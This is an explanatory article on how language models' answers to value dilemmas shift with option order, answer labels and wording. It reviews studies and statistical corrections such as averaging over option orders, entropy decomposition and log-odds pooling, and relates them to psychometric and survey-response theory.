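# Correcting language models' answers to value questions for option order, labels and wording

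## Why a model's answer to a value question changes with how it is asked

A value question asks a language model what it prefers, approves of or would choose, and has no correct answer. Researchers use such questions to compare companies' products, to audit a system before people rely on it, or to find out whose cultural norms its choices resemble. But the answers depend on details that should not matter. A model may pick one side of a dilemma when that side is listed first and the other when the order is reversed. Changing the option letters or slightly rewording the question can have the same effect. Several procedures correct for this, each at some step between asking the question and recording the answer.

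### From probabilities to an answer

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, based on the string so far. To produce a reply, a program picks one token using those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the reply is complete.

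A forced choice shortens this to a single step. The prompt states a question, lists the options behind answer labels such as A and B, and asks for the label and nothing else. For example:

> A friend is about to leave her job to live off her paintings. You think the paintings are not good enough to sell. She has not asked for your opinion. What would you do?
>
> A. Tell her what you think.
> B. Keep quiet.
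>
> Answer with one letter.

Telling a painter that you dislike her work might spare her a ruinous year, but keeping quiet respects a decision that belongs to her, and your taste could be wrong. Either choice is defensible. Won, Jang and Kim (2026) use dilemmas of this kind in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, including one that sets candor against care, and write them so that no law, safety rule or contract settles the matter.

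Suppose a model gives the token A, which stands for "tell her", a probability of 0.70 and the token B a probability of 0.30. A readout is the rule that turns these probabilities into an answer. The simplest readout takes the more probable label, so the answer is always "tell her". Another draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which gives "tell her" in about seven runs out of ten. With open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, researchers can look at the probabilities directly. In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) read the model's scores for the letters A to D at the end of the prompt and take the largest. Companies that sell access to a model over the internet rarely expose such numbers, as Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) point out in *GYROval*, so with those models researchers have to ask the same question many times and count the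 answers.

If the two options are swapped, so that A stands for keeping quiet and B for telling her, the model might give A 0.60 and B 0.40. Its more probable answer is now to keep quiet, whereas in the first version it was to tell the friend the truth. This can happen without any malfunction, because the probabilities depend on the whole text of the prompt, including its letters and the order of its lines, and the two prompts differ. A person sees at once that the question is the same, but no step in the model's arithmetic forces the two results to agree. Training can bring them close together, and with some models it does.

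Human moral judgments also shift with the order of the scenarios and with the wording, as *Do large language models rank moral values?* notes. This 2026 study asks models which of two wrongs is worse and shows them every pair in both orders.

### Letters and places

In the example, the model favoured the option labelled A both times. This could be label bias, a preference for the letter A whatever option it labels, or position bias, a preference for whichever option is listed first. An ordinary prompt cannot be used to distinguish the two because A always comes first.

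Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tried to separate the effect of an option's label from the effect of its position. They gave 20 models multiple-choice exam questions, many of them from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 school and professional subjects with four options per question. Some models chose certain letters much more often than others. On a sample in which each letter was correct equally often, a Llama model with 30 billion parameters answered A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%, while GPT-3.5 leaned towards C.

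One way to measure the imbalance is to compute the model's accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is A, B, C and D. A model that leans towards C will do well when the answer is C and badly when it is another letter. The standard deviation of the four accuracies is zero for a model without a lean, and it was 5.5 percentage points for GPT-3.5 on MMLU.

In one experiment, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C from top to bottom. Because each letter could now appear in any position, an imbalance caused by position should have averaged out, but it only fell from 5.5 to 5.1. In another experiment, they deleted the letters and had GPT-3.5 write out the option it chose, and the imbalance fell to 1.0. They conclude that most of the bias comes from the letters.

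The drop to 1.0 in the second result combines the effects of two changes, because deleting the letters also meant that the model had to produce a whole phrase instead of a single token. Not every model behaved like GPT-3.5. For the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the imbalance on MMLU rose from 7.5 to 9.6 without the letters, which Zheng and colleagues read as a sign that its label bias and position bias had been partly cancelling each other. They also tried telling GPT-3.5 that the options were in random order and should get fair consideration, but the imbalance rose slightly, to 6.1.

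All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and the split between the effects of letters and positions may well be different in current ones. Studies disagree about which options even the older models favour. Didenko and colleagues cite a survey study of 43 models that found a lean towards the letter A, and other work that found a lean towards the last option. It is also unclear why a particular model leans a particular way. Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern even among models of one family trained on the same data.

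The distinction between an option's letter and its position matters less when someone asks the question about the paintings in both orders, because swapping the options changes both. It matters a good deal when someone tries to solve the problem by dropping the letters.

### The size of the effect in current models

Recent models differ greatly in how much option order affects their answers. Won and colleagues gave nine models 18 value dilemmas, asking each dilemma 20 times in each order. They counted the dilemmas on which a model mostly chose the same letter in both orders, and so switched sides. GPT-5.5 did this on none of the 18, Claude Opus 4.8 on 11 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on all 18. A model answering at random would favour the same letter in both orders on about six dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.8's count is clearly above that, but the nine recorded for Claude Sonnet 5 is not.

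The same model's results can also vary with how it is accessed and whether it reasons before answering. The figure of 11 for Opus 4.8 comes from Anthropic's command-line program. It fell to seven through the company's programming interface, and to four with step-by-step reasoning switched on. DeepSeek's model went from 18 to four when it could reason first. Claude Opus 5, a newer model, still gave the same letter in both orders on three of the 18 dilemmas in Korean with reasoning available, though on at most one in English.

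*The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) asks models which of two attributes a future update should improve. Swapping the order of the options changed the winner in 18.8% of pairs for GPT-5.6-Terra and in 46.2% for Claude Sonnet 5. However, most of the order and label effects were small in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how far models give way to a user's opinion.

The exception in that study, GPT-5-mini, leaned towards the first option by 15.8 percentage points when it restated its answer freely, but towards the last option by 12.9 points in a forced choice and by 23.3 points when it had to reply yes or no. *STONIC* (2026), which tests models' values through several kinds of task, also found differences between models. When models chose between their own earlier answer and alternatives, position had a significant effect in all 18 cases that qualified for the test, with ten leaning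 towards position A and eight away from it. The lean therefore has to be measured for each model and reply format, because no single correction for order fits every model.

The order of the options matters most when they are close in value. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) offered models pairs of options in both orders. When one option was plainly better, position decided none of 1,260 choices, but it decided more as the options came closer in value. The study measured the strength of a preference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two options' probabilities, after removing the effect of position. The average was 6.1 when one option was plainly better, or odds of roughly 450 to 1, which the effect of an option's letter is unlikely to overturn. For options designed to be equally good, the average was 1.8, or about 6 to 1.

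Exam questions show the same pattern. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) examined 41 open-weight models on 12 benchmarks and found that the answers that change with option order are mostly those where the two leading options have similar probabilities. When a question whose answer changes is compared with one whose answer doesn't, the first typically has the smaller gap between those probabilities about 85% of the time. This is a problem for value questions, because people who write dilemmas deliberately choose ones with two defensible sides, and these are the cases where order has the most influence.

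Some of the measured change is not about order at all. Models sold over the internet can answer the same prompt differently on different occasions, and a swap will pick up that noise too. Ok and colleagues checked this on MMLU with three current OpenAI models, comparing two calls with the same order against two calls with different orders:

| Model | Answer changed, same order | Answer changed, different order |
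|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6-luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

The difference is clearly more than chance only for GPT-6-luna. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on ten models that rated the sentiment of film reviews on a five-point scale. Reversing which number meant "very positive" changed between 8.5% and 19.5% of the ratings when the models always gave their most probable answer. With random sampling, the change exceeded run-to-run noise for six of the ten models. A flip rate, the share of questions on which the chosen option changes with the order, is therefore hard to interpret for these models unless researchers also run the same prompt twice.

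GPT-5.6-Terra's rate was 6.7% on exam questions and 18.8% on choices between attributes. We would expect a difference in this direction if answers are less stable when the options are close, but it is weak evidence because the two studies used different prompts and numbers of options. Small models do much worse on exam questions as well. Khan and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters changed their answer in 42% and 28% of comparisons between orders, respectively.

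### Correcting without an answer key

One exam question in Ok and colleagues is what type of energy a radiator gives off. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, chose A in all four orders of the options, so its answer was heat, electrical, solar and light energy in turn. When heat was not option A, it still received a probability between 0.32 and 0.44, and averaging the probabilities over the four orders makes heat the top answer. We can tell that this is an improvement because we know that a radiator gives off heat.

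Even on exam questions, a correction can make answers steadier without making them better. When Ok and colleagues combined each option order with its reverse, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the share of questions on which the model settled firmly on a wrong option rose by 6.2 points. Without the answer key, these wrong answers would have counted as successes along with the correct ones, because both had stopped changing.

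The question about the paintings has no answer key, so if a correction moves a model from keeping quiet to telling the friend, nobody can check whether it moved the model in the right direction. The imbalance measure of Zheng and colleagues cannot be computed here, because it counts correct answers. Consistency can still be measured, but it is easy to achieve without revealing anything about the model. For example, a procedure that always returned whichever option comes first alphabetically would have a flip rate of zero.

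A forced choice also excludes the answer "no preference". Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *BayesJudge* that choices between two options cannot show how often the honest verdict would have been a tie. A 70 to 30 split in favour of telling the friend is equally consistent with a model that is never indifferent and one that is indifferent nine times out of ten and has the same 70 to 30 lean the rest of the time. The paper also proves that answers with the options in only one order cannot separate a preference from a position bias, but answers in both orders can if the bias is equally strong in each.

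The most common correction, averaging over option orders, is based on that second result. It means asking the question with each option in each position and averaging the results for each option. Removing a label prior, as PriDe does, means estimating how much probability the model gives each letter regardless of the option behind it, then dividing that out. Reading answer probabilities means using the model's probability for each answer instead of a sampled reply, so a slight preference can be measured without drawing many samples. Pooling across paraphrases means combining the answers to several wordings that are meant to have the same meaning.

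## Deciding what the average is meant to estimate

In the example of the friend who paints, the model gave "tell her" a probability of 0.70 when that option came first and 0.40 when it came second. The average, 0.55, might estimate an underlying leaning that the option order pushes up or down, or it might be only the midpoint between the answers to two different prompts. An auditor who reports that the model slightly favours candour is assuming that the underlying leaning exists.

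### From written replies to a single probability

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) formally defined this kind of average in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, and researchers still use their definition. They start with one dilemma in one question form. A model can express the same choice in many ways, such as "A", "I would tell her", or a sentence about honesty that means the same thing. The action likelihood of an option is the total probability of all the replies that express that choice.

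The number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can list them all, and many companies do not reveal the probabilities. Scherrer and colleagues therefore sampled five or ten replies to each form of a question, sorted them into options with a set of matching rules, and used each option's share of the replies as an estimate of its probability.

The next step brings in the other forms. The marginal action likelihood of an option a is a weighted average of its action likelihoods over all the forms z in the set:

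P(a) = Σ w(z) · p(a | z)

Here p(a | z) is the action likelihood on form z, and the weights w(z) add up to one. We can read w(z) as the probability that somebody uses form z. P(a) is then the probability that the model chooses a when somebody picks a form with these probabilities and asks once.

The formula does not specify the weights. Ideally they would match how people put such questions to a language model, but Scherrer and colleagues point out that this would require a model of how a typical user asks. They leave the choice to the analyst and warn that different weights can lead to different conclusions. In their own study, they used three templates, called A/B, Repeat and Compare, put the two options in both orders under each, and weighted the resulting six forms equally.

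The weights given to different question forms can change which option a model seems to favour. Suppose that, averaged over both orders, a model gives "tell her" a probability of 0.9 when asked to name a letter, 0.8 when asked to repeat the option it prefers, and 0.2 when asked to compare the two options directly. Equal weights give 0.63, so the model seems to favour telling the friend. An analyst who thinks that users mostly ask for comparisons might choose weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, which give 0.39. Adding question forms can have the same effect, even if nobody intends to change the weights. If a colleague writes four more comparison templates and the model gives 0.2 on each, the equally weighted average over all seven is also 0.39.

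A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest values that go into it, so if "tell her" gets more than 0.5 on every form, it has a majority whatever the weights. Reporting the lowest and highest values next to the average takes no extra work and shows the reader how much the choice of weights can change the average.

Weights are easier to choose for option order than for wording. There is no reason to prefer one order of two options over the other, so by symmetry both should get equal weight. An analyst can't use the same argument to decide how many templates should ask for a comparison and how many should ask for a letter.

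Researchers must also decide how to score refusals. Scherrer and colleagues drop replies that choose neither option, and they enter 0.5 for a form that yields no valid reply. A model that picked "tell her" with a probability of 0.95 on five forms and always refused on the sixth would therefore score 0.875, with its refusal counted as perfect indifference. To keep refusals rare, they also told some models not to reply that a language model cannot answer moral questions. For those models, the average describes how they answer under an instruction that an ordinary user would not give.

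### Separating doubt from disagreement

An average of 0.5 can come from a model that is torn on every form, or from one that is sure of itself each time but changes sides. Scherrer and colleagues separate the two cases with entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a set of probabilities p(a), the entropy is

H = −Σ p(a) · log₂ p(a)

and its unit is the bit. An even split between two options has an entropy of one bit, a split of 80 to 20 has about 0.72, and certainty has zero.

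They compute two diagnostic numbers. One is the average of the entropies on the separate forms, which is high when the model is unsure however the question comes. The other, question-form consistency, depends on how far the answers on each form lie from the overall average. For a single form, the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(z) = Σ p(a | z) · log₂ [ p(a | z) / P(a) ]

D(z) is zero when the answers on form z match the average and grows as they differ more from it. Consistency is one minus the average of D(z) over the forms, so a model whose answers never depend on the form scores one.

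The two numbers are parts of one total. Write H(z) for the entropy on form z and H(P) for the entropy of the averaged answers. Then

H(P) = Σ w(z) · H(z) + Σ w(z) · D(z)

The proof is short. The logarithm of a quotient is a difference of logarithms, so the definition of D(z) turns into

H(z) + D(z) = −Σ p(a | z) · log₂ P(a)

We now take the weighted average of both sides over the forms. On the right, only p(a | z) depends on the form, and its weighted average is P(a) by definition, so the right-hand side becomes −Σ P(a) · log₂ P(a), which is H(P). The identity holds for any weights, provided the same weights appear in all three terms.

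The divergence term also has a direct meaning. It is the amount of information, in bits, that the question form carries about the answer. Here are four models that each give one value on half of the forms and another on the rest, or the same value throughout:

| Probability of "tell her" | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy per form | Divergence between forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
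| 0.50 on every form | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.82 and 0.18 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 0.70 and 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

The top two rows have the same average and the same total entropy, so a reader given only those figures could not tell the two models apart. But the first model's answer is a coin toss, while the second gives a firm answer that depends on the form of the question.

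The bottom row shows the paintings example. Its most probable answer flips with the order, but the divergence is only 0.07 bits because the probabilities were close to even in both orders. A flip rate would count this as a full reversal, since it records only whether the most probable answer changes and not how far the probabilities move. A study that reports only one of these measures leaves the other unknown.

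With few replies per form, sampling alone produces some divergence. If a model is equally likely to choose either option on all six forms, the true divergence is zero. But the estimated shares will usually differ between forms by chance, so the measured divergence averages about 0.06 bits with ten draws per form and about 0.14 bits with five. An effect as small as the one in the painting example would be hard to distinguish from this sampling noise.

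### The MoralChoice survey

In 2023, Scherrer and colleagues applied these measures to 28 models, ranging from an 80-million-parameter version of Google's Flan-T5 to GPT-4. Their survey, MoralChoice, has 687 clear scenarios and 680 ambiguous ones. In one clear scenario, a driver approaching a pedestrian can either slow down or accelerate and hit them. In one ambiguous scenario, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help end her life. GPT-4 drafted the clear scenarios, and human annotators removed those they found debatable. The researchers wrote 100 of the ambiguous scenarios by hand and had an older OpenAI model produce variations.

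Most models chose the sensible action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. Seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leaned clearly to one side in the ambiguous scenarios too, with an average entropy of 0.7 bits, or roughly an 80 to 20 split.

Some small models were uncertain even about the clear scenarios, and the decomposition showed two causes. Google's smallest Flan-T5 and two small models from the BigScience project gave much the same unsure answers on every form. Three early OpenAI models, text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001, were confident on each form but inconsistent across forms. Their choices changed with the order of the options and with the template. Most of the 28 models were confident on each form, some consistent across forms and others not. Scherrer and colleagues write that the confident but inconsistent models appear to hold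 specific beliefs, but that no robust interpretation of those beliefs is possible.

Scherrer and colleagues set a lenient threshold for consistency. They count a model as certain if its average entropy per form is below 0.7 bits, and as consistent if its consistency is above 0.6, which allows up to 0.4 bits of divergence. The third model in the table above, which answers "tell her" with a probability of 0.82 on half of the forms and 0.18 on the other half, passes both tests. A model could therefore take opposite sides of every dilemma depending on the form and still be classed as consistent and certain. Being in that group is weak evidence of a stable preference, although this does not show that any of their models switched sides in this way.

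All the models in the survey are long out of date, but the method is still in use. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models on a subset of the ambiguous dilemmas. They used the same three templates and two orders, drew ten replies per form, or 60 per scenario, and measured the probability of the action that breaks a moral rule. The median was below one half for 19 of the 22 models, and most companies' newer models were less likely to break the rules than their older ones. The uncertainty that Scherrer and colleagues found in ambiguous cases has largely disappeared.

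Sauter and Schirmer describe the measure as invariant to question forms and option orders because it averages over them. This is true in the narrow sense that the result doesn't depend on which of the six forms is drawn, but it still depends on which six forms are in the set.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) also used entropy but did not vary the form of the question. It put each scenario to four models six times and treated low entropy as a sign of internal consistency. Repeating a query measures how much a model's answer varies from one draw to the next. If the wording and order stay fixed, the divergence term is zero by construction, so a model that reverses its answer whenever the options are swapped would look perfectly consistent.

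### A fixed value with errors

The most familiar way to understand such an average is as an estimate of a fixed quantity from noisy measurements. An astronomer who measures a planet's position many times gets slightly different results because the weather and the instruments vary. If many small, unrelated disturbances push the readings up as often as down, their average is a good estimate of the planet's position. With a language model, the quantity being estimated is the model's value, and the disturbances are the option order, the labels and the wording.

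Psychologists took this idea over for mental tests in what became classical test theory. They split an observed score into a true score and an error:

O = T + E

The standard account is a 1968 textbook by Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick, and *Measuring the Mind* (2005) calls their treatment arguably the most influential in the history of psychological measurement. Unlike astronomers, Lord and Novick could not treat repeated measurements as independent readings of the same thing, because people remember their previous answers, learn from the test and get tired.

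Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002), in *Functional Thought Experiments*, describe how Lord and Novick got around this by borrowing an imaginary experiment from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. An interviewer asks a Mr. Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, then has to "wash his brains" and ask again, many times. Mr. Brown is not sure how he feels, so he sometimes approves and sometimes does not. His true score is the share of approving answers in this endless series. Borsboom and colleagues object that the series is a fiction, since truly independent observations of the same person do not exist.

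A language model can be asked the same question repeatedly under very nearly identical conditions. A new conversation with an open-weight model starts from the same parameters and keeps no trace of the last one, and Scherrer and colleagues cleared the context before every question. Companies can change a model behind its interface during a study, but for a fixed model, the probability of an answer on a given form of the question is a real frequency that anyone can estimate as closely as they like by repeating the question.

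This justifies using the frequency but does not show that there is a fixed value behind it. In the theory of errors, the claim that disturbances cancel out is an assumption about the world, and it can be false. An astronomer with a bent telescope will get the wrong position however often they look. In classical test theory, the errors cancel by definition, because the true score is the average of the observed scores and the error is the remainder. The model that alternates between 0.95 and 0.05 has a true score of 0.5 over the forms and errors of plus and minus 0.45. These errors cancel, as they would for any pattern of answers. Even a questionnaire that added up unrelated things, such as a person's shoe size and their views on tax, would have a true score.

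The definition also doesn't specify what varies between imaginary repetitions. If the form is fixed and only the random draw of the reply varies, a lean towards the first option is part of the true score. If the order of the options also varies, the same lean becomes error. Researchers therefore decide what to treat as noise when they choose which forms belong in the set.

Even where a fixed value exists, the average may not equal it. Suppose a model always prefers to tell the friend but, for an unrelated reason, gives the wrong label in one reply out of five. Its average is 0.8, the same as that of a model that really favours keeping quiet one time in five. Psychometricians have a related debate about whether a test's total score represents one underlying quality, and *Practical Implications of Sum Scores Being Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment* discusses how hard it can be to produce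 evidence that it does.

The MoralChoice results give some support to the fixed-value reading. Across the ambiguous dilemmas, the averages of GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 had a correlation of at least 0.75 between any two models. A lean that is the same on every dilemma could not produce this, since adding a constant to a model's scores leaves the correlations unchanged, so the averages must depend on something in the dilemmas. But Scherrer and colleagues computed the correlations only for models that had already passed their tests of certainty and consistency, and every form of the question contained the same description of the situation. Models with similar training might answer alike when given that description and answer differently when given another account of the same events.

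### Constructed answers

Survey researchers have argued about the same question since the 1960s, because people's answers are unstable too. In a 1980 American panel, interviewers asked people the same questions twice, six months apart. Only 45% to 55% answered the same way both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, attributed such instability to people who have no real opinion but politely pick an option almost at random. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* replied that a person's answers can vary over time even when they do have an attitude. The political scientist Christopher Achen argued for the purest form of the fixed-value reading in 1975, claiming that people hold true, very stable attitudes and that vague survey questions cause most of the variation in their answers.

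Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, rejected both accounts. They noted that "measurement error" makes up half or more of the variation in answers to a typical attitude question, and that so little is known about its source that the term is mostly another name for unexplained variation. In their theory, most people hold a mixture of considerations, meaning reasons to favour one side or the other. A question brings some of these to mind, more often those that recent events or the questionnaire have touched on, and the person answers with the average of those considerations. People therefore form their answers when they are asked. Some psychologists similarly describe attitudes as temporary constructions.

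One of their cases is a teacher who told an interviewer in May that the government should spend more because schools were in crisis. In June, the same teacher wanted spending cut because government was too big, and did not mention schools. The teacher showed no sign of doubt in either interview. In the terms used above, the answers had low entropy on each occasion and high divergence between the two.

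Zaller and Feldman tested the theory on a two-wave survey from 1987 in which people also said what had come to mind as they answered. When asked whether the government should guarantee jobs, 91% of those whose comments all favored the same side gave the same answer in both waves. Only half of those with evenly balanced comments did, though that group had just seven people. The theory also explains why an earlier question can change the answer to a later one. During the Cold War, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters work in the United States, compared with 73% of those first asked about American reporters in Russia.

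Making people stop and think did not make their answers steadier over time, although it was predicted to do so by leading them to consider more reasons. It may even have made less informed respondents less consistent. *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response* (Zaller, 1990) found that changes in wording shifted support in only two of four issue areas. Zaller later acknowledged that the model in his 1992 book overlooks some attitudes that are harder to shape.

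This theory has to be applied to language models with some care. A model that has to reply with a single letter computes its probabilities in one fixed calculation, so it does not search its memory at random for considerations. Different wordings of the prompt can still bring in different considerations. With reasoning before the answer, the considerations can also vary by chance, because the model may write about honesty in one run and kindness in another.

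In their main experiment, Sauter and Schirmer rewrote dilemmas to spell out the benefits of breaking a rule, describe the victims' suffering vividly, or replace strangers with family, without changing the available actions. Nearly all of the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. In a survey of 132 people, the vivid descriptions shifted answers by about 10 points and family ties shifted them by about 12. Sauter and Schirmer treat these rewrites as changes to the situation. Replacing strangers with family plainly is one, but the vivid descriptions are a less clear case because they add feeling but no new consequences. The definition of marginal action likelihood doesn't prevent an analyst from counting them as paraphrases, which would change the average.

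If answers are constructed, the average can still be informative. Zaller and Feldman say that a poll in which 55% approve of a president shows a balance of considerations, not the number of people with a settled opinion. Similarly, a language model's average can show that it chose to tell the friend 55% of the time over this set of question forms, weighted this way. Someone who plans to use the model with similar questions may need exactly that figure.

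### Adding and reweighting forms

A stable average cannot show which of the two readings is right. Zaller and Feldman describe a person whose considerations are 80% liberal and 20% conservative, and who answers each time from whichever consideration comes to mind. Over many interviews, this person will give the liberal answer 80% of the time and will seem to have a fixed attitude that the questions measure badly. They point out that researchers on Achen's side had repeatedly found this pattern.

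For the same reason, an average that settles down as forms are added does little to show that the model has a fixed value. Suppose a model's probabilities vary from form to form with a standard deviation of 0.30. If the forms are independent draws from one pool, the average has a standard error of about 0.12 over six forms and about 0.06 over 24, whether or not the model has a fixed value. Six forms made by crossing three templates with two orders are not independent draws, because each template appears twice.

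The two readings predict different results when the new forms are of a different kind. If there is a fixed value and the errors are unrelated to it, two sets of forms written by different people on different principles should give the same average, apart from chance. Changing how the forms are weighted should also make little difference once the set is large. If answers are constructed, each set has its own average. Many wordings that mention the friend's feelings should shift the average towards keeping quiet, and many that mention her savings should shift it towards telling her. Adding more wordings of either sort would only give a more precise average for that sort. The same reasoning applies to replacing the forced choice with another instrument, such as a rating scale.

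Some kinds of movement are compatible with a fixed value. A form might push every answer in the same direction, for example because the model tends to say yes. In log-odds, the simplest version of this is

log-odds on dilemma i in form z = v(i) + e(z)

where v(i) is the model's value on the dilemma and e(z) is the push from the form. Changing the weights now moves the average log-odds of every dilemma by the same amount, so the level depends on the weights but the differences between dilemmas do not. A researcher can check this by fitting the equation and looking at what is left over. If a form pushes towards candour on one dilemma and towards care on the next, by more than sampling noise would explain, a single value per dilemma plus a single lean per form cannot describe the model.

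Sauter and Schirmer compare two versions of a dilemma by subtracting the average for the original from the average for the rewritten one, using the same forms for both. If the rewriting has the same effect on every form, the difference doesn't depend on how the forms are weighted, so the shifts they measure may be more trustworthy than the averages for the original dilemma.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests a similar idea for factual beliefs. It assumes that one hidden number, the model's belief, determines its choices, and that the probability of an action can only rise or only fall as the belief grows. It then checks whether adding a second hidden number explains the behaviour better. If the belief guides the choices, the true outcome should not help predict them once the belief is known, and for capable models it usually helps little. That last check can't be used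 for value questions, which have no fact to compare with. The comparison between one hidden number and two could be, and it would make the claim that a model has a fixed value falsifiable.

What the average should estimate may well depend on whether the option order or the wording is varied. Swapping two options adds no reason to choose either, so it is natural to treat the effect of the swap as error around whatever leaning the model has, at least where that leaning is clear. A new wording can introduce a new reason, in which case the changed answer may be a reasonable response to a slightly different question.

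## Averaging over option orders

To correct for option order, an analyst can ask a value question in several orders and average the results. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose balanced orders, meaning a set in which every option appears equally often at every position.
2. Ask the question in each order, in a fresh conversation each time, and record the probability of each answer label.
3. Translate the labels back into options.
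4. Combine the numbers for each option.

The third step is easy to get wrong. In the question about the friend who paints, the model gave A a probability of 0.70 in the first order and 0.60 in the second, but A meant "tell her" only in the first. The probabilities for "tell her" were therefore 0.70 and 0.40, with a mean of 0.55. Averaging the two figures for A gives 0.65, which measures the model's lean towards the first position and its label rather than its preference for telling her.

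### Choosing the orders

A question with K options has K! (K × (K − 1) × … × 1) possible orders, and each order requires one call to the model.

| Options | All orders | Rotations | One order and its reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 24 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 120 | 5 | 2 |

Using every possible order balances everything about the order, including which options come before which, but it soon requires too many calls as the number of options grows. Zheng and colleagues therefore used rotations, which repeatedly move the first option to the end: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC. Each option appears once in each position across the four calls. They got similar results with other sets of four orders that had the same property.

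Asking a question with the options in one order and then in reverse takes two calls however long the list is, but it puts each option in each position equally often only when there are two options. With four, ABCD and DCBA keep A and D at the ends and B and C in the middle, so a preference for the first position helps only A and D. Averaging over the two orders does cancel a bias that grows or shrinks in equal steps down the list, because each option's two position numbers add up to five. Using only two of the four rotations also leaves the positions unbalanced, as Khan and colleagues point out.

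Rotating four options barely changes which ones are neighbours, since B directly follows A in three of the four rotations. Khan and colleagues compared the answer from four rotations with the answer from four rotations of the reversed list. The two answers differed on 19% of exam questions for the smaller Qwen3 model and 15% for the larger one, down from 42% and 28% when each answer came from a single order. About half of the order sensitivity therefore remained even though each option appeared equally often in every position.

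An analyst can run both sets of rotations, which needs eight calls. The set ABDC, BCAD, CDBA, DACB, familiar from the design of experiments, needs only four, as many as one set of rotations. In it, every option appears in every slot once and directly follows every other option once. Zheng and colleagues got similar results from different balanced sets, which suggests that the gain over one set of rotations may be small.

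### Combining the answers

The simplest rule takes the mean of each option's probabilities across the orders. Another multiplies each option's probabilities, takes the K-th root for K orders, and rescales the results to add up to one. This is the same as averaging logarithms, or averaging the log-odds when there are two options. The third, majority vote, returns the option that wins in the most orders.

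A vote is of little use for two options in two orders, because it ties whenever the two orders give different answers, as they do in the painting example.

For two options in two orders, the mean probability and the mean log-odds always favour the same option, though they can differ in how strong the preference looks. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of telling the friend in the two orders. Their mean is above one half when p₁ > 1 − p₂. The log-odds of p₁ are then greater than the log-odds of 1 − p₂, which equal minus the log-odds of p₂, so the mean of the two log-odds is positive.

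With more options, the mean, the product and the vote can produce different winners. Suppose one option gets 0.90 in one order and 0.10 in the other three, while a second gets 0.05 in that one order and 0.35 in the other three, with the rest split evenly between two other options. The first option has the higher mean, 0.30 against 0.275, but the second wins by product and by vote because the first leads in only one order.

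Khan and colleagues compared all three rules on exam questions and found almost no difference in accuracy but a larger one in stability. For the smaller model with its weights compressed to four bits, 27% of answers still changed between the two sets of rotations with averaged log-probabilities, 31% with mean probabilities and 33% with votes. Averaging log-probabilities gave the smallest share of changed answers in all eight settings where the model still performed above chance.

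A practical drawback of averaging log-odds is that it magnifies small differences between probabilities near zero or one. If the probabilities of telling the friend are 0.999 and 0.05 in the two orders, averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability gives 0.88. Changing the first probability to 0.9999 raises this result to 0.96, but raises the mean of the two probabilities by less than 0.001.

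The problem is worse when researchers can only count sampled replies. A model that tells the friend with probability 0.953 will do so in all ten replies about 62% of the time, and a count of ten to zero has infinite log-odds. A common remedy is to add one half to each count, which turns ten to zero into log-odds of about 3. The estimate then depends partly on the correction, and only sampling more replies really solves this.

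### How bias weakens the mean

Suppose a model favours telling the friend by v = 1 in log-odds, and a bias adds b = 2 to the log-odds of whichever option comes first. The log-odds of telling her are then v + b = 3 when that option comes first and v − b = −1 when it comes second, which give probabilities of 0.953 and 0.269. Without the bias, the probability would be 0.731.

Averaging the log-odds gives (3 − 1) / 2 = 1, or a probability of 0.731. The bias cancels because it is added in one order and subtracted in the other. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 0.611, which is on the correct side of one half but makes the preference look less than half as strong, at 0.45 in log-odds. This happens because the curve that converts log-odds into probabilities flattens towards zero and one, so coming first raises the probability of telling her by only 0.22, whereas coming second lowers it by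 0.46.

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, give an exact formula for the shrinkage. Let u be the gap between the two options' probabilities in a model with value v and no bias, and let t be the gap between the two slots in a model with bias b and no preference. In symbols, u = tanh(v/2) and t = tanh(b/2), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. The gap between the options is (u + t) / (1 + ut) in one order and (u − t) / (1 − ut) in the other. The average of the two is

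u · (1 − t²) / (1 − u²t²)

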